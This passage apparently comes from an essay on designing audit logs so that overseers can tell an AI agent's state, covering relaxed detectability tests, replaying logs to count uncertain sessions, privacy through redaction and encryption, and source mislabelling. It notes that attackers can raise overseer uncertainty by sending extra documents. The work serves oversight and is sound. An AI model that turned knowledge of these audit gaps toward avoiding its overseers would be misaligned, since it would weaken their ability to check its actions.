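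The strong test may also seem too strict, because one unlikely pair of runs is enough to fail a schema that usually works well. A designer can relax the test by requiring fewer pairs of states to be distinguished, by letting an auditor use later entries, or by requiring certainty about the state only periodically.

A designer can also measure how much a failing schema leaves uncertain by replaying past logs and counting how often the estimate contains a listed pair. Suppose the two-state agent reads something in each of 1,000 sessions, but reads outside documents in only 100 of them. With the original log, every session has an uncertain stretch. Once the log records sources, the overseer is certain throughout 900 sessions, although both schemas fail the strong test. The count covers only past sessions, and an attacker can make uncertainty more frequent by sending the firm more documents.

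Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. An overseer would learn the most about an agent from the same documents and emails that contain the most about its users. *Auditable Agents* suggests recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashed summaries in place of the content, but says it hasn't established which of these methods keep a log good enough for an audit.

The trimming procedure helps here by identifying details the overseer doesn't need. In the two-state model, a label such as "counsel" or "stranger" is as informative as the full email address. The designer can separately test whether a copy of the log for outsiders would be opaque about private matters, such as which client the agent is serving. *Verification and Enforcement of Strong State-Based Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) shows how to enforce that kind of secrecy, where possible, by disabling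 transitions before the system starts.

But a log with only the necessary fields can be insufficient if the model is wrong. If the harness labels a stranger's address as "counsel" because it closely resembles counsel's address, an auditor who has only the label can't discover the error. Storing the full address encrypted, under a key that the overseer can use only during an investigation, would preserve the evidence without exposing it day to day.
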